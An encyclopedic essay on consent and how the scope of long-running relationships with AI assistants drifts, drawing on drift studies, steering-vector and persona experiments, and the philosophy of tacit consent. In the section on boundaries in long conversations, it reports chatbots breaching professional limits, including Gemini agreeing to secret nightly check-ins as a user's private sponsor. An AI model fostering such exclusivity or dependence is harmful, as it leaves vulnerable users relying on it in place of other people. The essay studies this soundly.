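# Consent and changes of scope in long-running relationships between people and AI assistants

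## What the scope of a relationship with an AI assistant is

An AI assistant is a program that converses in ordinary language and carries out tasks for its user. The best known, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are general-purpose chatbots. People often start using one for something narrow, such as editing or coding, and keep using it for months or years. Over that time its role can grow, often without anyone deciding that it should. Someone who started with editing might later talk to the assistant about a divorce or have it send email in their name.

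Consent is permission that a competent person gives freely, understanding what it covers. People usually consent to something that one party can describe in advance, such as an operation, a research study or a loan. An arrangement that grows through use fits this model badly, because it may have grown without anyone describing it and asking for permission.

### How separate chats acquire a history

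An assistant's language model produces each reply from the text it is given, which by default includes the current conversation but not earlier ones. A user who mentioned a sick parent on Monday would have to mention the parent again in a new conversation on Thursday. A product with memory stores information about the user, as short notes or as a searchable archive of old chats, and adds the relevant parts to the text the model is given in later conversations. The assistant can then open Thursday's conversation by asking about the parent.

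*The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) contrasts AI assistants with search engines, where each exchange ends once the question is answered. It points out that trust and intimacy between people usually follow repeated interaction over time, which an assistant that stores earlier exchanges can also provide. "Relationship" here means a series of interactions with a shared history, and implies nothing about whether the software has feelings. Part of that history is in the user's own memory, so switching off the assistant's memory does not erase it.

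People's histories with an AI assistant can be long. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT records of 300 people who had used their legal right to obtain their own data. The average participant had held about 460 conversations over 714 days. The study required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so these were committed users, but they are the people for whom the question of changing terms arises.

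### General-purpose assistants and companion apps

Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, are chatbot products for friendship, romance or emotional support. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) notes that companions and assistants increasingly run on the same architectures, and distinguishes companions by their relational purpose and the configuration that serves it. *Digital Companionship* (2025) places ChatGPT and Replika at different points on one spectrum. The products differ considerably more in how people use them than in their technology. Of the sessions that companion-chatbot users donated for *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 80.3% involved seeking emotional and social support and 68.0% involved romantic or intimate role-play.

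The difference between companion apps and general-purpose assistants that matters for consent is whether the user chose a role for the software at the start. Someone who installs a companion app has done so before typing a word, even if the relationship later goes somewhere unexpected, while someone who opens ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet has not. Personal use happens mostly on general-purpose assistants. Rainie and Husser (2026), in a survey report also titled *The Rise of AI Companions*, asked 1,000 US adults who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes which chatbot they used most. Of these, 54% named ChatGPT, 27% Gemini and 1% Character.AI.

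### How common emotional use is

Discussions of emotional use tend to rely on two figures, about 25% of users and about 3% of conversations. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites both.

The 25% figure is less reliable than it looks. It comes from *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health* (Stade, Tait and colleagues, 2025), which found that 24% of the US adults surveyed used large language models for their mental health. That is a share of everyone surveyed, not of AI users, and the sample probably included too many technology enthusiasts. A conservative correction lowered the estimate to 13 to 17 million people, or about 5 or 6% of US adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) supports a figure closer to 25%, but as a share of chatbot users. In its February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, one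 in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support. Only about half of adults used chatbots at all, so this is roughly a fifth of users.

Broader definitions give bigger numbers. Rainie and Husser's group makes up 27% of adult internet users, but it includes people who used AI for amusement. Only 32% of the group, or about 9% of adult internet users, had used it to discuss their feelings. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites an estimate that 8% of adults in Britain use AI for emotional purposes every week.

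Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classed 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations as "affective", a category that covers interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship and role-play. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations. Such figures depend heavily on how the category is defined. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), about 6% of conversations sought guidance on what to do in one's own life, and a quarter of those were about careers.

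A fifth or a quarter of users can discuss emotional matters with an assistant even if only 3% of all conversations are about them. Suppose all users hold the same number of conversations, and a quarter of them devote 12% of theirs to emotional matters while the rest devote none. Emotional conversations then make up 0.25 × 0.12, or 3%, of the total. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, studied 766 people with a median history of about 106 conversations. Mental health averaged 3.1% of conversations among participants with few depressive symptoms, and 5.7% among those with moderate or worse symptoms. At 3%, someone with 106 conversations would have had about three on mental health in a year or so, which is enough to answer yes when a survey asks about such use.

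A platform average of 3% could also include users who confide in the assistant every night, and it counts an hour-long conversation at midnight the same as a request for a synonym. Anthropic's 2025 analysis did not follow individual users, so it cannot show whether many people confide a little or a few confide a great deal.

### Five dimensions of scope

The scope of a relationship with an AI assistant is what the relationship covers. Scope has five dimensions: the assistant's role, the subjects the user brings to it, the information it stores, its authority to act, and how far the user relies on it. Any of these can change without the others, though they often change together.

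Role is the part the assistant plays, such as editor, tutor, adviser or confidant, and it determines which behaviour is appropriate. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined user who writes of feeling lonely and depressed, with nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it cannot discuss the user's personal life and suggests looking for other resources. That reply looks like a malfunction if the chatbot is a mental-health screener in a wellness app, but like a sensible limit if it is a maths tutor. A role can also change on its own. When a student asks the assistant that has been polishing an essay to examine her on it instead, the essay is the same, and the product stores nothing new and gains no new powers.

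Subjects are the matters the user brings to the assistant. For example, a user who has been asking for advice on cooking might start asking about tax. The assistant is still an adviser, but a mistake about tax can do more harm than a mistake about cooking.

The information an assistant stores can grow even when the conversations don't change. For example, a user might ask for running advice for a year and then turn memory on. She asks the same questions as before, but the assistant now keeps a record of her injuries, her weight and the times when she is out of the house.

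Authority to act is what the assistant may do without asking each time. Manzini and colleagues describe assistants that use tools such as inboxes and calendars and carry out tasks without users specifying every action. When an assistant goes from drafting replies to sending them, only its authority changes. It still writes the same replies, but an error now reaches the recipient.

Reliance is how much would go wrong, or how much the user would miss, if the assistant disappeared. It varies widely among people whose use looks similar from outside. The Imagining the Digital Future Center, which ran Rainie and Husser's survey with the Elon University Poll, reports in a summary that 24% would greatly miss talking to AI about personal matters and 36% would not miss it at all. Reliance can also rise without any visible event, as when a user who used to check every edit stops checking. No setting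 changes, there is no permission to grant, and the user may not notice, so reliance is the hardest of the five to ask anyone to agree to.

### A change of scope or a change of topic

A user who asks about a rash in the middle of a month of spreadsheet work has changed the topic, and most such changes don't affect the relationship. A change of scope carries over into later conversations. It alters what the user can expect, what the product holds or may do, or what the user has come to depend on.

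Some cases are borderline. Shi and colleagues give the example of a worker who asks an assistant for help with a tense email and, while explaining the background, vents about a colleague. The assistant may sympathise as well as help with the wording. This could already count as a change of scope, because the assistant may remember the quarrel and because, Shi and colleagues argue, one good experience of this sort makes people more likely to turn to AI for support again. But the venting was part of getting help with the email, and the worker may never do it again, so it is better to call this single exchange a change of topic. It becomes a change of scope when the worker comes back to talk about the colleague with no email to write, or when the product brings up the quarrel in a later chat. Shi and colleagues would draw the line earlier, since they want assistants to notify users as soon as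 an exchange shifts from task support to emotional support. That rule would apply to a great many exchanges like this one.

### Three ways scope changes

Sometimes the user asks for a change of scope, for example by connecting a calendar, naming the assistant or telling it how to address them. In Rainie and Husser's survey, 28% had given their chatbot instructions about how to treat them and 19% had named it, while 55% had customised nothing.

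Scope can also drift, changing in small steps without anyone deciding on the result. In the histories that Karnam and colleagues studied, the topics, the roles people gave ChatGPT and the personal data they disclosed all shifted over time.

The provider, the company that runs the assistant, can also change the product. When Replika's maker withdrew features, users felt they had lost a best friend. Earp and colleagues call relationships with AI "layered" because a third party shapes the conversation.

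The scope of a relationship can change through a user's request, a provider's update or gradual drift, and these routes can combine. A provider that turns memory on for everyone has made a decision about stored information, but may also have sped up a drift in the assistant's role that it never considered. The routes still need to be distinguished because they differ in who could have raised the change. A user who asks for a change has already raised it, and a provider can tell users about an update beforehand because it knows the date before they do. Drift has no obvious moment for discussion, so anyone who wants to raise it has to choose one and explain the choice.

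### An invented example: Dana

Dana is an invented user of a general-purpose assistant with memory switched on. In January she uses it to edit job applications. By March she is also talking to it about being laid off. By May she confides in it every night. In June she gives it access to her email so it can read and answer messages from recruiters. The provider does not change the product during these six months.

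| | January | March | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Editor | Editor, sometimes listener | Confidant | Confidant and agent |
| Subjects | Job applications | The layoff as well | Whatever is on her mind | Her correspondence as well |
| Stored information | CV and work history | How the job ended | Months of private disclosures | Contents of her inbox as well |
| Authority to act | None | None | None | Reads and sends email |
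| Reliance | Low; she checks each edit | Somewhat higher | High; part of every evening | High, and now practical too |

The only event that looks like a decision came in June, when Dana approved a request for access to her email. The request did not mention that the software about to answer recruiters in her name also held everything she had told it at night. The same permission would have meant something different in January, when the software held only her CV. March is harder to classify. If Dana had mentioned the layoff once, to explain a gap in her CV, that would have been a change of topic. But she kept returning to it, and the assistant went from editor to confidant between March and May without the change happening on any particular day.

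Which of these changes should someone have raised with Dana? She could have raised them herself, or the assistant could have done so during a chat, or the company that runs it could have, but each knows different things. Raising them also might not have helped. Dana might have dismissed a notice without reading it, or agreed to everything and carried on as before. She might also have felt rebuked and stopped talking to the only listener she had at that hour.

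## How scope drifts without a decision

Dana, the invented job-seeker, began by using the assistant as an editor and came to use it as a confidant without deciding to. The psychiatrist Marlynn Wei (2026) named this kind of change "relational drift" in the preprint *Cascades of Drift*. In relational drift, a chatbot gradually moves into more intimate roles, such as adviser, confidant or something close to a therapist. Wei treats it as one of eight kinds of drift in long conversations with AI, which also include the slow erosion of a user's independent judgement.

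Relational drift is mainly a change in the assistant's role, though what the user talks about and how much they rely on the assistant tend to change too. It happens partly as users come to expect different things from the assistant, and partly as the model's replies change when a conversation becomes more personal.

### How a task turns personal

People often can't explain a task without giving some personal detail. Shi and colleagues give two examples: someone who asks for help with a text apologising to a partner reveals guilt about the fight, and a patient preparing questions for a doctor reveals anxiety about their health. The user has only asked for wording, but the reply may include some sympathy or a kinder view of the situation. The user then learns, without having looked for it, that the assistant can offer this kind of support.

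The next time something goes wrong, it may be late, or the user may have complained to the same friend twice that week. The assistant is available and won't get tired of the subject. At some point the user opens the assistant with no task at all, and after enough such evenings they turn to it first. Each step is too small to feel like a decision and is reasonable given the one before.

In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 18 US adults whose use of AI had become more personal. They interviewed all 18, and eight also kept a diary for four weeks. Most had started with work or school assignments, planning or looking things up. Later they were asking about relationships, venting, or trying to diagnose themselves. Many did not notice the change as it happened. One participant, who said "I actually don't remember how I got started," noticed it only after wondering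 why a conversation had been so upsetting.

Noticing rarely made participants stop. They knew that chatbots flatter people, and many had written instructions telling theirs not to. They also worried about dependence and about who could read what they had typed. They continued because the alternatives were worse or too expensive. One could not afford $200 for therapy, or even the reduced rate at an online therapy service. Another didn't want to wear out friends by always complaining. Some participants did set limits or leave, but Vecchione and colleagues conclude that people lacked options, and that telling them about the risks would not provide any. This weakens the case for proposals, such as Shi and colleagues', to notify users when a chat turns emotional.

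The study is good evidence of how drift feels from the inside, but it cannot show how common drift is. Vecchione and colleagues recruited only people who already used a chatbot for their emotional health at least once a week. Someone who vented about a colleague just once, while writing an email, would not have qualified. Participants also described how the drift began from memory, because the diaries started long after it did.

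### What one conversation does to the next choice

Interviews also can't show whether talking to an AI changes whom people want to talk to, or whether people who already wanted such a listener found one. To test this, researchers have to assign at random who talks to whom.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with about 850 recruits each. Participants recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. About two-thirds chose the AI. Regardless of their choice, the researchers randomly assigned each person to a five-minute text conversation with an AI or a human and told them which they had got. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o in one experiment and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Both models had the same instructions to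 be supportive as the human listeners. The main analysis covers 944 people who shared an experience.

Earlier research tended to find that people rate an AI's supportive messages above a human's. In these two experiments, people rated the AI higher than human listeners for empathy and enjoyment only if they had chosen to talk to an AI. Those people were also more satisfied than people who talked to a human, by 1.2 to 1.3 points on a seven-point scale. People who had wanted a human but got an AI were about half a point more satisfied than people who talked to a human, a difference that appeared only when the researchers pooled the two experiments. An automated rating found the AI's messages equally empathic whether or not the person had wanted an AI, so the difference in people's ratings seems to have come from how they received the messages.

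The conversation also affected what people wanted next. Of those who had just talked to an AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI for a future emotional experience, compared with 45.5% of those who had just talked to a human. The effect appeared whether people had originally wanted an AI or a human.

After the conversations, people assigned to an AI were more willing to choose AI again than people assigned to a human, but most of that gap seems to come from people who met a human stranger and liked it more than they had expected to. Among people assigned to a human, the share choosing AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Among those assigned to an AI, it barely rose, since by the paper's own counts about 68% had chosen one beforehand. These before-and-after comparisons are rough because the wording of the question changed slightly.

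The changes in belief help explain this. After five minutes with an AI, people rated its emotional support about a point out of seven higher than they had expected to. Those who had wanted a human now rated the AI's support as highly as those who chose an AI had before their conversations. Human listeners did not beat expectations on support, but people found them 1.2 points less judgemental than they had feared, and beliefs about judgement were among the strongest predictors of whom people chose. Someone who always takes a problem to the assistant therefore keeps learning that it is more supportive than expected, but never gets the chance to learn that people are less judgemental than feared.

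### A month of daily conversations

A preference stated straight after one conversation may not last. Shi and colleagues therefore also report a 28-day study, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. At the start and the end, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could pick more than one option.

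| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, start → end | Would choose a human, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

People who used the assistant every day but kept to non-personal topics hardly changed their preferences. Shi and colleagues conclude that preferences shift only when conversations turn personal. The open-ended group slightly complicates that conclusion. An automated classifier labeled only about 10% of this group's conversations as emotional support, compared with 43% in the personal group, yet its preference for AI rose almost as much. Its preference for humans fell less, and that fall was not statistically distinguishable from the non-personal group's. Because these participants were not told to confide in the assistant, their condition is the closest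 to ordinary use, and their results suggest that a modest amount of personal talk may be enough to shift preferences.

Participants were more likely to say they would choose AI at the end if it had validated their feelings more often, or if they had described their problems to it more often. These are correlations, and people who were already warming to the AI may have told it more. The outcome is also a stated preference, and the study did not record whether anyone called a friend less often. Even in the personal group, 72% said they would still choose a human.

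Shi and colleagues describe the pattern in all of these results as path dependence, meaning that earlier choices influence later ones. In their essay on "stumbling" into AI support, they compare it to confiding in a colleague. If the colleague responds warmly, you go back to the same person next time and gradually stop considering other people. Shi and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger with AI, because a colleague is sometimes busy or in a bad mood and the assistant never is. They also argue that companies' incentive to maximise engagement strengthens it.

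Drift can change what users want, which complicates asking them about it later. If someone had asked Dana in January whether she wanted a confidant, she might have said no. By May she might say yes and mean it, but partly because she had spent months confiding in the assistant. Whether she consented to the change by going along with it is a separate question.

Users can also carry expectations from one product to another. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 users of AI companions chat once a week with a generic chatbot the researchers had built. Participants at first saw it quite differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. This suggests that a user can bring a role from another product without relying on the new product's memory. Because all the participants already had a companion, the result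 provides little evidence about people who have only used an assistant for work.

### When the assistant seeks a relationship

Some assistants encourage closeness more than others. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied this trait directly to see how it affected people. They used Llama 3.1 70B, a model anyone can download and alter.

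A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a "steering vector", another list of numbers that shifts the model toward one trait, in this case relationship-seeking, when added to the model's own list. If *h* is the model's list and *v* is the vector, the altered model computes with *h* + λ*v*, where λ sets the strength of the shift. They made five versions, from λ = −1 (cold and formal) to λ = +1 (most relationship-seeking). The trait included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of investment in the user. A written instruction could have produced something similar, but a user might override it during the conversation, and its effect would have been harder to increase in small steps.

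In the main experiment, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to emotional topics or to UK policy debates, and to a model with or without access to their earlier chats. On attachment scales from 0 to 100, people with the relationship-seeking versions felt about 10 points more understood than people with the relationship-avoiding ones, and about 6 points sadder when conversations ended. They also relied on the AI slightly more and disclosed slightly more.

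The sadness at parting grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Meanwhile, the relationship-seeking versions' lead in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points to 4.

Users also rated relationship-seeking versions 14 points higher on a scale from tool to friend. That is the difference between people who used different versions, not a change in anyone's view over the month. Views had formed by the end of the first week and then did not change, and on average people still saw the AI as more of a tool. A user's idea of what an assistant is may therefore settle early and depend a good deal on a tone the provider chose.

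Reliance differed in that talking about emotional topics raised it by almost 9 points, about three times as much as the relationship-seeking trait did. The gap between emotional and political conversations widened over the four weeks. What people talk about with an assistant seems to predict how much they will come to depend on it better than how friendly it is. Access to earlier chats mostly made no difference to attachment, which is surprising because people often blame memory for it. A month may be too short for memory to matter, but the result is evidence against treating the memory setting as the main cause of drift.

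The effects of warmth on attachment peaked at around λ = 0.5, and people found the most relationship-seeking version less appealing. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same trait. Scores trended upward, and the median 2025 model scored about 0.28. Ordinary assistants were already closer to the level that produced the most attachment than to the neutral one.

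### How the model moves away from its default character

Companies train a language model to answer as a helpful assistant, but the same model can play many other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models each play up to 275 characters and compared each model's internal activity in those roles with its activity as the default assistant. The characters differed mainly in how assistant-like they were, with evaluators and consultants near the assistant end and ghosts and bards near the other. The Assistant Axis is the line between the default assistant's activity and the average activity of the other characters, and any reply has a position on it.

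The researchers then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns (a turn is one message and its reply), with another AI playing the user. The models stayed close to the default during coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. This happened in all three models, whichever AI played the user. The models moved away from the default when the user disclosed emotional vulnerability and stayed close to it when the user asked for a clearly bounded task.

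Movement along the axis does not show that the model has become a confidant, or that anything bad has happened. In a separate test, models that moved further from the assistant were more likely to answer harmful requests, but the correlation was moderate and much depended on the character. A model playing a demon did worse than one playing an angel at about the same distance. Companies could limit this movement. Lu and colleagues kept the models' activity within its normal range on the axis and cut harmful answers to manipulative role-play prompts by nearly 60%, with no loss on the ability tests they ran.

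A model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message and only weakly on its earlier position. So a model that has moved during a conversation about grief would probably move back if the user asked about a spreadsheet. On this evidence, the model is largely following the user rather than slowly turning into something else.

### Boundaries that give way in long conversations

Internal measurements don't show what a user would read. *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested the replies themselves, using 50 simulated patients who talked to DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3 for up to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 played the patients and judged whether a reply had crossed a boundary, for example by promising that everything would be fine, taking on a professional role, or presenting the chatbot as the user's main support.

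When patients followed a fixed script that grew gradually more demanding, 87% of conversations reached a breach, with the first at turn 9.21 on average. When patients adapted to each reply and pressed on any sign of softening, 88% did, but the first breach came earlier, at turn 4.64 on average. Both averages exclude conversations without a breach.

One simulated patient was a 29-year-old father who had recently stopped drinking and distrusted the health system. He wanted the chatbot to act as his private sponsor. Gemini mentioned some limits, such as being unable to message him first, but agreed to nightly check-ins and to keep them "just between you and me". This was a change of role by the standards of any profession, yet it took only a few minutes and nothing in the product marked it.

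The researchers wrote the patients to push toward a breach, so these figures don't estimate how often real conversations go wrong. About half of the breaches were over-confident reassurance, which is a bad habit but not a change of role. Taking on a professional role made up about 20% of breaches, and language suggesting dependence or exclusivity about 12%. The test does show that checking a single reply would have missed most of these failures, since the early replies were usually fine.

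### Why a stance can outlast its instructions

Lu and colleagues found that the latest message matters most, but *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* (Chen, 2026) shows that earlier turns still have some effect. Chen scored replies on whether they pointed users toward other people or presented the AI as their only support. Each conversation began with a system prompt (hidden instructions from the developer) that set the model to behave in one of these two ways. After some turns, Chen replaced the system prompt with a generic one and continued both conversations with identical neutral messages.

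The two stances stayed about 60 points apart on a 100-point scale, and waiting did not close the gap. In a related test, adding turns that pushed the model off course changed its stance, and only deleting those turns from the history restored it. This is probably because a model rereads the conversation each time it replies, so enough earlier replies in a certain manner can guide it as the instruction used to. The effect levelled off after about six turns.

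This is compatible with Lu and colleagues' result. A user's latest message can strongly affect a model's reply, but when that message is neutral, the conversation history still has an influence. Chen also found that the effect didn't require a special prompt. When a generic assistant took over a conversation that already encouraged dependence, most of that stance persisted.

The evidence for this idea is limited. Chen used small open models, with seven to nine billion parameters. Human raters agreed on scores at the extremes of the scale, but no better than chance in the middle, where most real conversations probably fall. The models also had the whole conversation in context, and it is untested whether a stance survives when memory keeps only parts of the conversation. When someone starts a new chat every evening, their own expectations may do more than the software to continue the relationship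 from one chat to the next.

In practice, the user discloses something, the model replies more intimately, and the user discloses more. *Technological folie à deux*, by Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, argues that the serious cases, which include delusions and suicide, need to be explained as an interaction between human biases and chatbot tendencies. Those cases are real, but the paper calls them edge cases, and most drift probably has far less serious results.

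### Harm, benefit and what nobody has counted

Many people are glad of the change. Vecchione and colleagues' participants valued having someone to talk to at once, without judgement and at little cost, and some said that the chatbot helped them put their feelings into words. Most used it to supplement other support, when a therapist was unavailable or a worry seemed too small to bring to a friend. One man who had given up therapy, partly because of the cost, said that having somewhere to let things out made him feel much less lonely, so it would be odd to describe his case only as a failure of consent.

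Measured effects on wellbeing are smaller than people have hoped or feared. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, relationship-seeking AI slightly improved people's mood just after a conversation, but this wore off over the month and left no discernible effect on emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 of a standard deviation. The emotional-topics group was no worse off than a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, while the politics group had improved. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations may have taken up time people could have spent on something more beneficial. This explanation is tentative because they did not randomise people between the one-off and month-long groups.

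Averages can hide people who do badly. In the same trial, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency forming. They estimate that combining relationship-seeking AI with emotional topics produced one extra case for every 11 people. But the classification is based on how people's ratings changed over four weeks and is not a diagnosis, and nobody yet knows how many of these people would develop a problem.

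No one knows how often drift harms people or how often they welcome it. Vecchione and colleagues studied people who had already drifted, Cheng and colleagues simulated their users, and the month-long trials told most participants what to talk about. To find out, researchers would have to follow a large group from their first ordinary task, let them use the assistant as they pleased, and compare those who drifted with similar people who didn't. They would also need to know what the assistant had replaced, because a growing preference for AI is a loss if it displaces a good friend, but perhaps not if the person would otherwise have been lying awake.

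Asking people whether they welcomed the change may not settle it either. One of Vecchione and colleagues' participants told the chatbot things she didn't want to burden her friends with, and kept using it although she thought it encouraged her to overthink. She said she had no person to talk to instead, and wished she did.

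## Whether continued use counts as consent

By May, Dana was confiding in the assistant every night. She knew it was an AI and nobody made her do it, so by continuing she seems to have agreed to what the relationship had become. Whether she did depends on what consent is for and what giving it requires.

### What consent does and what makes it valid

Consent makes some acts permissible that would otherwise wrong a person. Surgery, for example, would be battery without the patient's permission. Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, borrows the philosopher Tom Dougherty's image of a perimeter of rights around each person's body, property and life, which consent relaxes for a particular purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, people consent to an act under a certain description. A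 man who lets a doctor touch him to check for cancer has not agreed to the same touch for any other reason.

Writers on medical consent broadly agree on its elements. *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) lists them as disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent itself. Disclosure means that the other party explains what it proposes to do, and comprehension means that the person understands the explanation. Voluntariness means that nobody else controls the decision. Competence is the ability to perform a task, here deciding, and it varies with the task and over time. Someone may be competent to agree to a simple, low-risk procedure but not to a complicated and dangerous one. A person in an acute manic phase may be unable to make a decision that they could make a month later.

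Faden and Beauchamp do not treat these elements as a checklist. A doctor who already understands the operation she needs can give informed consent without anyone disclosing anything. A patient who hears a full explanation may merely submit to treatment, as a child submits to a school principal's punishment, without authorising it. To authorise something is to use your own authority to give someone else the right to act, and to take on some responsibility for what they do. People can authorise broadly, letting the other person act within general guidelines, or narrowly, for one carefully described procedure.

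### Real permission and valid paperwork

Faden and Beauchamp argue that "informed consent" has two different meanings. It can mean an autonomous authorisation, which a person gives intentionally, with substantial understanding and without substantial control by others. It can also mean consent that satisfies an institution's rules, regardless of what the person understood or intended.

A person can authorise a procedure without giving legally valid consent to it, and the reverse is also possible. Faden and Beauchamp imagine Carol, a 19-year-old who gives a kidney to her injured twin after detailed discussions with the transplant team. Carol has authorised the surgery, but her consent has no legal effect because her state sets the age of consent for surgery at 21. A patient could give legally valid consent without authorising the procedure under a North Carolina statute, which treated a signed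 form as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient had not.

When Dana approved access to her email in June, she satisfied the product's rules. But she authorised what followed only if she realised that the same software held months of things she had told it in confidence. Faden and Beauchamp would judge consent rules by how rarely they reject people who have truly authorised something or accept people who haven't. A permission screen that people tap without reading accepts many people who haven't truly authorised what it allows.

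### Consent as a waiver

Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, describe consent as waiving particular obligations, prohibitions and rights in controlled and specific ways. If an act would breach none of these, there is nothing to waive. *Consent in Clinical Research* applies the same reasoning to medical studies, where consent is plainly necessary if a researcher would otherwise infringe someone's right.

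This makes the question about Dana much narrower. The assistant would wrong her by sending email in her name without permission, but it doesn't need her consent to listen to her talk about being laid off, because she brought it up.

Faden and Beauchamp would probably not ask for consent there either. They accept that doctors can make many routine, low-risk decisions alone, and that a patient could authorise a doctor to make all of them. They differ from Manson and O'Neill more over what good consent looks like. Faden and Beauchamp want the person to substantially understand what they are authorising, while Manson and O'Neill argue that consent can never be fully specific or explicit, and that more specific consent is not always ethically better. On Manson and O'Neill's view, an assistant that asked Dana about everything would not necessarily treat her better than one that asked about two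 or three things that mattered.

### What fixes the limits of a permission

Suppose Dana turned on memory in January so that she could stop pasting in her CV. The setting offered to "remember things you discuss", and by May the memory also held what she had said about her fears and sleepless nights. If the limits of her permission depend on what she had in mind, she agreed only to the assistant remembering her CV, but if they depend on what she communicated, she agreed to all of it.

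Dougherty's book *The Scope of Consent* (2021) is about what determines the limits of consent. If only the person's thoughts count, the other party can break a limit that nobody told it about, but if only the words count, a company can get permission for almost anything by wording its settings broadly enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the book in support of the view that medical consent needs some outward expression, which can be as slight as not protesting when a nurse approaches with a syringe. It adds that the person's state of mind matters too, because consent requires some comprehension. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* likewise holds that people must understand what they are authorising.

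A reasonable compromise is that a permission covers what both sides could fairly have taken it to cover at the time. In January, "things you discuss" meant job applications, which would include a stray remark about the layoff. It probably would not include months of confidences, even though they fit the words. The company could reply that people talk to a general-purpose assistant about everything, so anyone would expect its memory to hold everything. That is a fair reply for users who switched memory on with no particular task in mind, but it is less convincing for someone who had used the assistant only for a CV and job applications, particularly since the company chose the wording and could have asked again.

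### The argument that Dana agreed by carrying on

The best case for saying that Dana consented doesn't rely on any setting. It runs as follows.

1. Dana was a competent adult who knew that she was talking to an AI.
2. She could stop at any time.
3. She kept choosing to talk, about subjects she picked herself.
4. A competent adult who knowingly keeps taking part in something, while free to stop, agrees to it.
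5. So Dana agreed to what the relationship became.

The first three premises are true or nearly true. The argument depends on the fourth, which is also often true. Jacobs points out that someone who orders champagne in a club has agreed to pay for it, even if nobody mentions a price.

Consent given by silence or by carrying on, which philosophers call tacit consent, depends on a shared understanding that the behavior counts as consent. Ordering champagne, for example, counts as agreeing to pay because everyone knows that it does. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tacit consent requires a "clear, noncoercive choice situation". A. John Simmons worked out what that involves in a 1976 article on whether people tacitly consent to their governments. In his main example, the chair of a board proposes moving the next meeting from Thursday to Tuesday at 8 am and asks for objections.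 The members agree by staying silent.

*A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* lists five conditions that silence must meet to count as consent. It must be perfectly clear that consent is called for, and the person must know this. The person must have a definite and reasonable period for objecting, and it must be clear when that period ends. Objecting must be reasonably easy, and its consequences must not be extremely harmful to the person who objects.

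Dana's case largely meets the last two criteria. She could have closed the app, deleted the memory or told the assistant to stick to cover letters. She would have lost little by doing any of these in March, but by May she would have lost the only listener she had late at night. That is a real loss, though for most people probably not an extremely harmful one.

Dana's case fails the other three conditions. Nobody told her that continuing to use the assistant would count as agreeing to anything, and she had no period for objecting and so no deadline. The board members' silence is an answer because the chair asked them a question. Nobody asked Dana one, so her continued use is not an answer. It looks like consent mainly because she could have left so easily.

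Joseph Raz sets a stricter standard. According to *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, he counts behaviour as consent only if the person believes that it will change what someone else may or must do. He gives the example of a park with a notice saying that all who enter must obey certain rules. Most visitors enter to enjoy the park and do not mean to take on an obligation. Dana typed to the assistant at midnight because she wanted to talk. She probably did not believe that she was giving a company permission to do something new, and if so, she did not consent by Raz's definition.

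European data-protection law similarly requires consent to come through "a clear affirmative act", as Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) note in *Can AI be Consentful?*. The law also lets companies process personal data on other grounds, so a company without a user's consent may still be acting legally.

The argument is still partly right. Dana's choices are good evidence that she wanted each conversation, and she would have little reason to object that the assistant replied. But her choices are much weaker evidence that she accepted all the cumulative effects of those conversations.

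### Why agreeing to each step need not mean agreeing to the total

The philosopher Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) describes a man who wears a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may turn it up by one setting, for which he gets $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each week he seems to have a good reason to take the money.

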